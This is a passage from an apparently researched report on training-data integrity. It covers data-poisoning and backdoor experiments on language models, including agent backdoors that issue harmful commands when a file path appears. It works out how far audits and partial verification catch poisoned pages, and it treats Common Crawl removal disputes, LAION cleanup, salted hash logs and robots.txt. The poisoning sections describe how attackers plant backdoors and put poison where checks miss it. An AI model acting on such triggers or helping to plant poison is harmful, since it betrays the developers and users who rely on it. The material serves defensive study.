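According to the formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a later experiment that used poisoned fine-tuning examples to make models output their training examples almost word for word. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of such outputs stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% for one model and between 5.96% and 6.34% for another as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

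### What further training did

The success rate of the language switch declined slowly when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. They then imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

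This is encouraging, but the test favoured the defender because the researchers knew the unwanted behaviour was answering in German and could train directly against it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't do that. The researchers say they have not established whether such backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

### A random audit

Suppose a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and an auditor reads a random share f of it. The chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)²⁵⁰. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

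1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.95
f = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012.

That is 1.2% of the corpus, or about 26 million pages for the October 2026 crawl, which has 2.16 billion. Reading them at one minute per page would take more than 200 people working full-time for a year. A crawl twice as large would require twice as many readers, but the attacker would still need only 250 pages.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad document in the sample. That is plausible for 400 random tokens, but much less so for a false statement in ordinary prose. If the auditor recognises only one bad document in ten, the sample has to grow to 12% of the corpus, or about 260 million pages. Software checks pages faster but raises false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, checking a sample of 26 million pages would flag 26,000 harmless pages along with about three poisoned ones.

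Some poisoned data may be impossible to recognise by checking one item at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The researchers think the clean lists helped the model connect German with the name.

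An auditor who read those 5,000 lists, or trained a test model on them alone, would have found nothing wrong. Adding clean data also made the attack stronger, contrary to the percentage view. However, Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning and an image classifier, and their language experiments used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples. So nobody knows whether the effect occurs when someone plants a few hundred pages in a web crawl.

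An auditor who deleted only the poisoned pages they came across would have to read 60% of the crawl, about 1.3 billion pages, to reduce 250 poisoned pages to 100, which was too few to work in the experiment. In practice, the first poisoned page would probably help the auditor find the rest. If the pages share a trigger phrase or a web address, a program can search the whole corpus for it.

### The unchecked tenth

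Suppose a developer verifies 90% of the pages in the crawl. Verification here means confirming who published the page and that the copy is unaltered, and having some reason to trust the publisher. If the attacker had placed 250 pages at random, about 25 would remain in the unverified 10%, too few for the attack in the experiment.

But attackers can often tell which sites sign their pages or appear on public lists of trusted sources, so they can put all 250 pages on other sites instead of placing them at random. The unchecked tenth of the dataset has 216 million pages, so the poison would make up about one in 860,000 of them. Checking the other 90% hardly changes the risk from this attacker.

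Verifying part of a dataset helps much more if the developer drops the unchecked pages, because attackers then have no easy place to put the poison. In this example, dropping them removes a tenth of the text. At present it would remove far more, since very few pages or images carry signatures.

A compromise would be to keep a random tenth of the unchecked pages. The developer would then retain 91% of the crawl, and the attacker would have to plant 2,500 pages to expect 250 in the training data. This would make the attack ten times as expensive, though some attackers could still afford it.

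Even the checked part isn't entirely safe, since a trusted newspaper may sign readers' comments along with its articles.

### The case for checking only a part

The best argument for partial verification is that it could prevent the cheapest attacks, such as buying a lapsed domain, and push attackers towards obscure sites that crawlers visit less often and quality filters are more likely to reject.

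Partial checking also reduces the number of pages an auditor has to read. If all 250 poisoned documents are in the unchecked tenth, the auditor needs to read 1.2% of 216 million pages, or about 2.6 million, instead of 1.2% of 2.16 billion. That would take roughly 20 people a year. A large laboratory could pay for that, but the audit works only if the readers can recognise the poison.

A curator who can check the publishers of only a few sites can still hash the whole crawl, so that others can later trace a poisoned page and remove it from future releases. A model already trained on the page would need further training or replacement.

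A developer could also reserve the strictest checks for sensitive subjects, such as doses for treating hives. This works well against false claims about a particular subject, because the attacker has to write about that subject. It works less well against backdoors, because the planted documents can be spread across many subjects. Hu and colleagues spread theirs over 20 technical fields with 500 topics each in an attack on models that operate a computer. A developer would do better to check every page that tells readers to download and run a program, whatever its subject.

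Not every attacker wants a backdoor, either. Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage models generally, and for that purpose the poisoned share of the data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares ε of poison and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

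Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a developer removes 90% of the poison, the remaining damage is 0.1^a of what it was. That is 32% if a is 0.5, 10% if a is 1, and 1% if a is 2. Partial cleaning therefore always reduces this kind of damage. The members of a loose campaign who poison their own websites also can't move as easily to unchecked ones as a single determined attacker can.

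### From gibberish to harmful actions

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is a nuisance, but most people worry about backdoors that do more. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach one of the largest models to steal data. To do that, a model has to recognise a situation and carry out a suitable action, which is probably harder to learn than producing gibberish.

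The study's longest run also used only 260 billion tokens of training data, whereas Qwen3 8B trained on 36 trillion, almost 140 times as many. The pattern may well continue at that scale, but nobody has tested it.

In the closest test so far, an October 2026 experiment, Hu and colleagues pretrained models on 100 billion tokens that included planted commands, then turned them into working agents through three stages of clean training. With the file path as the trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests in the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. A harmful action planted in pretraining can therefore survive later training, and larger models were more vulnerable in this range. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests wouldn't have revealed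 the backdoor.

The poison in these results made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents by the researchers' figures, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only on the largest model and only with a weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols inserted into the request. With that trigger, the model issued the command for 20.0% of requests at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They trained one model at each level and attribute the higher rate at the lowest level to noise. The backdoor was still there at 2,500 documents, but it rarely worked. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters.

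By contrast, Graf and colleagues found in their propaganda experiments that larger models kept less of a planted preference after instruction tuning. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the preference, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

Before instruction tuning, however, their results fit the idea that the number of documents matters. With 0.001% of the training text poisoned, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as many planted passages. Its size could also explain the difference.

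### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would combine the design of Souly and colleagues with that of Hu and colleagues. Researchers would plant a harmful command in ordinary prose, with an ordinary file path as the trigger. They would keep the number of poisoned documents fixed at 250, 2,500 or 500,000 while increasing the clean data from 100 billion tokens to tens of trillions. Each model would then go through the full training a commercial developer uses. Hu and colleagues say they couldn't afford pretraining at that scale, so a large laboratory would probably have to run it.

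If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents, matching the 0.1% attack in a corpus of 36 trillion tokens would take 180 million documents of the same length. If it depends on the number, 500,000 would still be enough. Placing even 500,000 would be hard for an outsider, who would have to try about 385 million pages at the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments. Placing 2,500 would mean trying about 1.9 million pages.

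If 250 or 2,500 documents reliably planted a harmful command at full scale, a developer who verified 90% of a crawl and trained on all of it would have little protection against a determined attacker. The developer would have to drop the unchecked pages or keep only a small sample of them. If the attack instead needed 0.1% of the data, partial verification would work much better. In the October crawl, the attacker would need about 2.2 million pages, or 1% of the unchecked tenth. An auditor who could recognise the poison and checked a random sample of 300 unchecked pages would have a 95% chance of finding some.

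## Keeping permanent records while honouring consent and removal

Every check on a dataset compares today's copy with an earlier record, so the checks work best if nobody can alter either one. But some content has to be removed. The beekeeping club may have put a volunteer's private phone number on its mite page by mistake, a newspaper may never have agreed to let anyone copy its articles, and some pictures are illegal to possess.

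Defenders of permanent records reasonably worry about deletion because it is also the easiest way to hide a poisoned page. People who want removal answer that a permanent archive can make the harm from one careless upload last. The two sides clashed publicly in November 2025.

### The Common Crawl dispute

On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that publishers' articles were still in Common Crawl's archive long after the publishers had asked for their removal. beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work* reproduces his most serious charge, that Common Crawl "appears to be lying to publishers".

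*Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, from the marketing news site PPC Land, summarises evidence on how Common Crawl handled removal requests. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023, and a Times spokesman said that November that Common Crawl had complied, but Reisner found many Times articles still in the archive. The Danish Rights Alliance asked in July 2024, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Yet the storage system's logs showed no changes to content files since 2016. The public search tool also wrongly reported "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains.

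The foundation replied the same day. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied lying to anyone. He wrote that the archive uses WARC, a file format common among libraries and archivists, and that Common Crawl can't edit those files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He also wrote that the search tool was never meant to confirm a removal, and that nobody at Common Crawl had claimed the work was instantaneous or complete.

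The percentages are the hardest part to defend. Skrenta told Reisner that nothing can be deleted from the format. If so, "50% removed" can't have referred to the archived files. It may have referred to entries hidden from the search tools, but the Times evidently understood it differently, since its spokesman said in 2025 that most of its content had been deleted. Skrenta didn't explain where the figures came from.

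The two sides also disagree about paywalls, though both may be partly right. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor, then cover it with a script. A crawler that doesn't run the script receives the whole text without logging in or breaking anything.

### Whether the files could be edited

The WARC format doesn't prevent deletion, because an archive's owner can replace a file with a copy that omits the unwanted page. News Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter from the American publishers' association to Skrenta, points out that Common Crawl's own terms reserve the right to remove any crawled content at any time.

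Deleting a page does affect the rest of its archive file. Each of the August 2026 crawl's 100,000 archive files holds about 21,000 pages in roughly 0.9 GB, and the index records where in the file each page begins. If Common Crawl cut out the club's page, all later pages in the file would move and their index entries would be wrong. Common Crawl could keep the index correct by overwriting the page with filler of the same length. This would still change the hash of the whole file, but not the hashes of the other pages.

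Skrenta is right about integrity only if users check whole files. If they check single pages, as Project Timestamper's program does, Common Crawl could delete one page and leave the rest verifiable. Removing the page's entry from the index files might do more damage, because the project timestamped those entries in blocks. Unless someone kept the old block, users could no longer verify the other pages listed in it.

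Scale is a better excuse than the file format for not removing articles. A large newspaper's articles are probably spread across many files in many crawls, so Common Crawl might have to rewrite much of its archive. Processing 10 petabytes would take about 12 days on 100 machines running at 100 MB per second each, plus the time to rebuild indexes and check the result. That is a serious job for a small team, but whether it gets done depends on money and priorities.

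### What has changed since

Common Crawl had started a public list of legal opt-out requests seven weeks before the dispute. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of the archive didn't know about these requests. In April 2026, the News Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to add hundreds of domains to the list, and by June it included more than 900 news sites under the association's name.

Deletion has progressed much less. The News Media Alliance wrote in April that some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for deletion. It also complained that the registry only records that these publishers asked to be excluded from crawls, and has no instruction to users not to use their existing content.

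In June, another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. It alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

No post on Common Crawl's blog up to late November 2026 announces a deletion from archived files. Content removed from the April crawl would also have to be removed from the experimental copy on Hugging Face.

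Distrust also affects archives outside this dispute. Nieman Lab found in May 2026 that more than 340 local American news sites were limiting the Internet Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *internet archive*. Large publishers had begun doing so because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the Internet Archive. An archive that could show it had honoured removal requests might keep more of its sources.

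### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Nobody defends keeping images of child sexual abuse, whereas publishers and archives can argue about copyright. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. To avoid looking at the pictures, Thiel used the dataset's safety scores to choose candidates, compared their perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images, and had a Canadian child protection centre check the matches.

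LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline within days. It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada had given LAION lists of hashes and addresses, and it removed 2,236 links that matched, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The removed links were equivalent to about 0.00004% of the 5.5 billion entries that remained. LAION said many of the links were probably already dead. But matching against lists can only find images that someone has already identified, so the count is of little use for estimating how many unidentified ones remain.

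LAION distributed only image addresses, so its own copy was easy to clean. But it could not delete the images from the disks of people who had downloaded them. The Stanford report recommended that anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B delete it or get help cleaning it. LAION urged users to switch to the new version, but nobody seems to have counted how many did.

Users could clean an old copy of LAION's dataset by comparing its list of links with the new list and deleting any that were missing from the new one. If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, this comparison would have produced a directory of them. LAION therefore also removed many millions of harmless links, so that comparing the lists wouldn't identify the illegal ones. Any public log of removals needs a similar precaution.

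The models were harder to withdraw than the list. The Stanford report had recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people had already copied the model. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of an unmaintained model.

### Deleting one page from a checkable record

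A record can still be checked after a deletion if the log contains only hashes and the content is stored elsewhere. In the earlier Merkle tree of four pages with hashes h1 to h4, h3 is the hash of the club's page, and the hash a combines h1 and h2. Suppose the volunteer whose phone number is on the club's page asks for its removal.

1. The curator checks that the request is genuine.
2. The curator destroys the stored page but leaves h3 in the tree.
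3. The curator signs a removal notice with the page's position, h3, the date and a general reason such as "personal data", and adds it to the log as a new entry.
4. Anyone who asks for the page receives the notice, along with h4 and a, which prove that h3 belongs to the tree.

The root stays the same. A user who downloads the three remaining pages can compute h1, h2 and h4 from the content, take h3 from the log and get the announced root. Proofs for the remaining pages still work, because a proof needs only the hashes of neighbouring pages, not their content.

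If the curator had removed the page without a notice, the user couldn't have computed the root and wouldn't have known whether the cause was a lawful request, a disk failure or an attack. With the notice, the user knows the cause, provided they believe the curator's reason.

Once a page is deleted from the public archive, nobody can examine it there, so a curator could invent a privacy request to remove an embarrassing poisoned page. Someone with an old copy could still hash it and prove that it had been in the snapshot. Curators could also give a suspected poisoned page to an independent auditor before deleting it. They couldn't do this with abuse images, which in most countries only the police and a few authorised bodies may hold. Removal notices that give reasons would at least let outsiders see how many pages a curator removes and notice a sudden increase.

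The log also cannot prove that the content is gone, because the curator may have a forgotten backup and thousands of users may have copies of the page. The signed notice makes the curator answerable if a copy turns up later.

Developers may also have a legal reason to prefer hashes. In October 2026, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic over the use of their lyrics to train its Claude models. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) explains that the owners allege that keeping the lyrics in a permanent library is an infringement separate from any training. The court hasn't ruled on this claim. If it succeeds, a developer who stored every training page forever so that auditors could check it would add to its liability, whereas a list of hashes contains no lyrics.

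### Guessing what a hash hides

A hash can't be reversed, but somebody can guess the content, hash each guess and look for a match. This is easy when the text is short, though impractical when it is long and unknown. Suppose the log hashes each contact detail separately, and one of them is a British mobile number. The number starts with 07 and has nine more digits, so there are a billion possibilities, and a program that tests a billion hashes per second would find it in about a second.

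Hashing a whole page isn't necessarily safer. The club will probably republish its mite page without the number, so someone could insert each possible number into the new text and hash the result until it matches the original hash. European privacy regulators generally treat a hash as personal data if someone could link it to a person in this way, so deleting the page but keeping a plain hash might not satisfy them.

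The solution is to add a secret random value r, often called a salt, before hashing:

h3 = H(r3 ‖ x3)

Here x3 is the page and r3 is 32 random bytes. While the page is available, the curator supplies r3 with it so that users can check the hash. When the page must be removed, the curator destroys both. Anyone trying to guess the number would then have to guess r3 as well, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try.

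Every page needs its own random value. If the whole crawl shared one, anyone who had checked one page would know it and could use it to test guesses about the others. At 32 bytes each, the values would take up as much space as the SHA-256 hashes.

This protects the volunteer only from people who never had the page. Someone who saved x3 and r3 before the deletion can still prove what the page contained. The salt also has to be included before the hash is timestamped. The page hashes that Project Timestamper dated have no salts, so adding them now would mean making new records without the old timestamps. Common Crawl's index also lists web addresses, which may include a person's name.

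Salting also has a drawback in the most serious cases. A hotline that knows the hash of an abuse image can search a list of plain hashes for exact copies, but not a list of salted ones. As one compromise, curators could compare new images with the hotlines' lists before adding them, and use salted hashes in the public log.

### How a website says no

Site owners mainly express permission through robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they may not visit. It started as a convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made it a standard in 2022. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit* that about 492,000 sites mention Common Crawl's crawler in the file, and roughly 95% of them do so to block it.

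Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke American law by circumventing the publisher's robots.txt instructions. The court dismissed that claim because such instructions are requests and don't control access, according to Mondaq's *In Re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Ziff Davis's main copyright claims continue. European copyright law gives a refusal more weight, since rights holders can opt their work out of commercial text and data mining if they do so in a machine-readable way.

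The file also works only for crawlers that identify themselves. On 2 November 2026, The New York Times sued Brave, which runs a search engine and sells access to its index to AI companies. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI* explains that Brave's crawler has no name of its own and follows the rules a site sets for Google's crawler. A site therefore can't exclude Brave without excluding Google. Brave hasn't yet answered the suit.

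Publishers also can't use their own robots.txt files to block crawling of copies on other websites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* describes a complaint alleging that books from pirate sites entered Common Crawl and then Google's training data.

Another weakness is that robots.txt lets a site state who may fetch a page but not what they may do with it. A newspaper may want readers to find it through search but not want developers to train on it. An IETF working group called AIPREF is trying to standardise such preferences. Its 2025 drafts would let a site attach a statement such as "train-ai=n" to its robots.txt file or to each page it sends, but wouldn't force anyone to obey it. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes discussions that were still under way.

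Rights registries list works or websites in a shared database instead. CommonsDB, for example, covers 6.5 million openly licensed works, according to Common Crawl's notes on the project's final conference. It identifies them by ISCC, a code computed from the content, so a match doesn't depend on the web address. That would help identify copies on other sites, although CommonsDB lists only works that people may use.

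| Signal | What it can express | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which named crawlers may fetch which pages | Standard since 2022, voluntary | Copies elsewhere and crawlers without a name |
| AIPREF | Which uses the owner accepts, such as training | Under discussion in mid-2026 | No power to enforce it |
| Common Crawl's registry | Domains whose owners sent legal requests | Public since September 2025 | No instruction to leave out older copies |
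| CommonsDB | Openly licensed works, identified by content | 6.5 million works | No refusals |

### Storing the permission with the page

A snapshot should store the permissions that applied when the crawler fetched the page. Without that record, a developer in 2030 can't tell whether a beekeeping club objected to crawling in 2026, because the club may have since changed its robots.txt file or closed its site.

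Much of this information already exists. The files that Paris (2026) lists for the August 2026 crawl include the robots.txt files that the crawler collected. The archive also stores the opt-out signals that some sites put in their pages or in the technical headers sent with them. Xue (2024), in *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols*, used the archived files to count the domains with such signals. Storing robots.txt files takes little space. Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl covered 45.5 million hosts, and if we assume 2 KB per host, their robots.txt files would take up 91 GB, about 0.02% of the crawl's size.

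The missing step is to link the two. For each page, the curator could record the robots.txt file's hash and capture time in the same log entry as the page's hash. A user could then prove that the club allowed the crawler on 9 August.

Publishers could object that developers would use such a record against them. If the club's robots.txt file didn't mention AI training in 2016, that only means nobody there had thought about it, and it would be unfair to treat the omission as consent ten years later. The record should therefore read "no objection found", not "permitted". Whoever controls a domain also controls its robots.txt file, so a stranger who buys the club's lapsed domain could grant or withdraw permission for it. An old permission is evidence of what was allowed on the day of the fetch, so a developer should also look for later objections.

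### What a later withdrawal should reach

In its submission to a British consultation, Common Crawl argued that opt-outs should apply to whoever uses the data for training, not to organisations that build archives. The best reason for this view is that linguists, historians and health researchers also use the archive, and a publisher that objects to AI training may not object to their research. But this approach works only if developers learn about the objections and act on them. Common Crawl could help by publishing a dated, machine-readable copy of its registry with every crawl and stating which uses the publishers object to. Skrenta rejected a milder proposal, that users should have to credit the archive's sources. According to PPC Land, he told Reisner, "We can't police that whole thing."

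Curators of derived datasets could then apply new removal notices to each release. Extracted text no longer matches the hash of the captured page, so curators would need to keep each document's capture identifier through filtering and deduplication. If the volunteer's page has near-copies, they also have to search for those. Developers who have downloaded the old release won't know about the change unless somebody tells them.

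Panchigar and colleagues propose to solve this with their content server. It logs who received each item and on what terms, including whether they may train on it and whether the owner can revoke permission. If a creator withdraws a work, they can use the log to find and contact every recipient. Panchigar and colleagues compare the system to digital rights management, which makes cheating riskier but not impossible. The log covers only content that developers fetch through the server, so it won't show that a developer took the same page from Common Crawl.

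Trained models are the most difficult case, because a model doesn't store pages separately and nobody can simply delete a page from it. Panchigar and colleagues leave this as an open legal question. The Elvis plaintiffs want the court to order the destruction of unauthorised copies, including any in model weights, and Fox Rothschild call that a remarkable remedy. However, regulators have imposed a similar remedy at least once. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photographs. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said that those regulators could order the erasure of a model if its developer had processed personal data unlawfully.

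Retraining a large model for every request would be absurdly expensive. Researchers have suggested splitting the data into parts and training a separate small model on each, so that a withdrawal affects only one. With 20 parts, removing a single page means repeating 5% of the training. But if 100 withdrawn pages are spread at random, the expected share of parts affected is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994,

and the developer has to repeat nearly everything. A single request from a news publisher may cover thousands of pages. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it no longer repeats the material, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

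The response should therefore depend on the harm. Anyone holding a copy of abuse images must delete them immediately, and a developer who finds them in the training data should also test what the model can produce and withdraw the model if necessary. The curator should delete the page containing the volunteer's phone number, and the developer should stop the model from giving out the number and leave the page out of the next training run. A publisher who objects to training could reasonably expect removal from the archive's next release and from all future training, while the courts decide whether it is owed anything for existing models.

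An author who used a Creative Commons licence is less able to withdraw permission, because those licences are irrevocable for anyone who follows their terms. Common Pile's curators can therefore keep an article whose author has since chosen a stricter licence, if they can prove which licence applied when they collected it. The stored record of permission matters most in this case, because the author's website will show only the new licence.

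## Who would run, pay for and enforce the system

Someone has to keep the snapshots, run the logs, answer removal requests and notice when a record is wrong. One view is that a single trusted organisation should do all this, as a land registry does for property. It would have one budget and one set of rules, everybody would know where to complain, and it could act within hours if an illegal image turned up. The opposing view is that several organisations should hold the records and check each other. If someone sues, buys, hacks or defunds a single keeper, everyone who relies on it is affected at the same time.

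Browser makers faced a similar choice over the certificates that identify websites, and their solution has been running long enough to judge.

### How browsers made certificate logs work

Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can vouch for any website, so one bad authority puts every site and its users at risk. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. That attack led to certificate transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, where anyone can see which domain names a certificate covers, who issued it and when it expires. The logs let a domain's owner find a false certificate after it is issued, but they can't prevent its issue.

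The logs were useful before browsers required them for every certificate. In 2015, the certificate authority Symantec admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domain owners, who included Google. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reported that the company had found several more with the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164.

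An authority could still escape this scrutiny by not logging its certificates, so the Chrome team decided that Chrome would refuse unlogged ones. The team announced the plan in October 2016 and asked for specific objections. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) explains that the team then moved the date to better support other browsers. According to the final notice, quoted in The SSL Store's *Just Kidding*, Chrome would show a full-page warning from version 68, in July 2018, on any site with a non-compliant certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Authorities had about 18 months' notice, and older certificates were exempt.

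Today a certificate needs signed receipts from two logs if it lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two must come from different log operators. Certificates without the required receipts "will simply fail to validate", according to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*.

This system combines both views, since several organisations keep the logs but a few browser makers hold the power to refuse. Google decides which logs count in Chrome and publishes a new list every day. If a copy of Chrome goes 70 days without a fresh list, it stops enforcing the rule.

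### Who watches the logs and who pays for them

Public logs help only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website names. The certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates, yet it learned of these only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them, and its staff mishandled the first two reports.

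Cloudflare's alerts did not cover IP addresses, and it had too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. It found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. It admits that the discovery was lucky, because most programs that use this service don't require logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs.

Too many alerts can be as bad as none. In Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, a customer describes switching off alerts for every site because nearly all were about routine renewals. Cloudflare no longer sends alerts about certificates it issued for the customer. Web pages change far more often than certificates, so a newspaper that asked for an alert about every changed page might get thousands a day. People monitoring a log of datasets would need narrower alerts, such as for a new signing key or a second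 root for the same release.

Some of the money for Certificate Transparency logs comes from the companies they are used to monitor. Let's Encrypt's *How LE Runs CT Logs* (2019) credits Amazon Web Services and the certificate authority Sectigo with covering a significant part of the cost of the nonprofit's log. Sectigo, which called itself the world's largest commercial certificate authority (Sectigo, 2019), was therefore helping to pay for a log meant to expose mistakes by certificate authorities. This conflict of interest is tolerable because anyone who monitors a log can detect a deleted entry, and because Chrome requires receipts from two log operators.

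Estimates of the cost of running a log differ widely. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt as saying its annual costs are "approaching seven figures", but argues that the database for 14 to 20 TB of new data a year shouldn't cost more than $200,000 even on Amazon's cloud. Costs are probably falling. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) presented a cheaper design, and after a year of trials its *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reported that it could run huge logs with "comparatively modest resources". Operators also have to commit their time, and Valsorda, who led Sunlight's design, tells newcomers to follow Google's and Apple's policies and to plan on staying for at least three years.

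A log for web crawls would grow by 0.83 TB a year (twelve monthly crawls with 69 GB of page hashes each), about a twentieth of MerkleMap's figure for certificates. Funding the log is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The bigger difference is who can spot a bad entry. The beekeeping club knows whether it asked for a certificate, so it can recognise a false one. It could also recognise an altered copy of its own mite page, if it looked. But if a stranger has bought the club's domain, the club may no longer be watching, and a log entry for the stranger's page looks like any other.

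### Who could refuse unlogged data

When a certificate fails in Chrome, the site loses visitors within minutes, so its owner has a strong reason to fix it. A dataset works just as well for training without a log entry, so somebody would have to create consequences for leaving the entry out.

Dataset hosts are the closest equivalent to browsers, because many developers get their data through them. Hugging Face could copy Chrome's approach by choosing a date and showing a warning on any dataset published after it that isn't in a public log. It doesn't seem to do this, and it accepts many datasets that don't state a licence. A strict host might also lose uploads to one with looser rules, and it couldn't enforce its rules on large laboratories that crawl the web themselves.

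Buyers of AI models could refuse any model whose developer won't identify its datasets by their logged roots. A single hospital or bank has little power to insist on this, but a government has much more. The agencies that wrote the 2025 guidance belong to governments that buy a lot of software, and those governments could start by requiring logged training data for a few sensitive uses. None of them seems to require it yet.

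Data Leverage, a blog about markets for data, argued in April 2026 that demand for attestations could come from regulation, purchasing rules, insurers, consumers, or developers who want to stop rivals from copying their models. It also observed that evaluating finished models has much more momentum and funding than documenting training data. This is understandable, since buyers can see a test result but can't see whether a dataset is clean. Insurers might be the least political source of demand, because they lose money when a model they cover fails. But they would need records of past losses to set a price, and confirmed losses from poisoned web data are hard to find.

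Regulators have the most power because they can fine a developer or restrict its model. They have started to require descriptions of training data, but not records that an outsider could check.

### The money behind the present keepers

Common Crawl is very small for an organisation that so many developers depend on. Grantable, a website that compiles American tax filings, gives these figures.

| Year | Income | Spending |
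|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 |

Common Crawl used to get almost all its money from the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. The Elbaz foundation's $450,000 grant in 2022, listed in Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, was nearly all of that year's income. AI companies then began to donate, and Common Crawl Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 lists $250,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic, together about 39% of the year's contributions. The Elbaz foundation gave $500,000 that year, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave $100,000. The new donations reduced Common Crawl's dependence on one family by increasing its dependence on companies that use its data.

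In his November 2025 reply to The Atlantic, Skrenta wrote that no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes, and the tax return contains no evidence against this. He also described the donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". That is harder to reconcile with the return, because the gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic equalled 83% of the foundation's spending in 2023.

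According to PPC Land, Skrenta told The Atlantic's reporter that running Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars", which is more than the foundation reported spending in any of these three years. Free hosting may explain the difference. Amazon supports the archive through a sponsorship programme for open data, according to Common Crawl's entry with the International Internet Preservation Consortium. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 10 petabytes would cost $2.4 million a year. If Amazon, which also develops AI models, covers that cost, it is the archive's largest supporter, although it isn't among the donors in the 2023 return.

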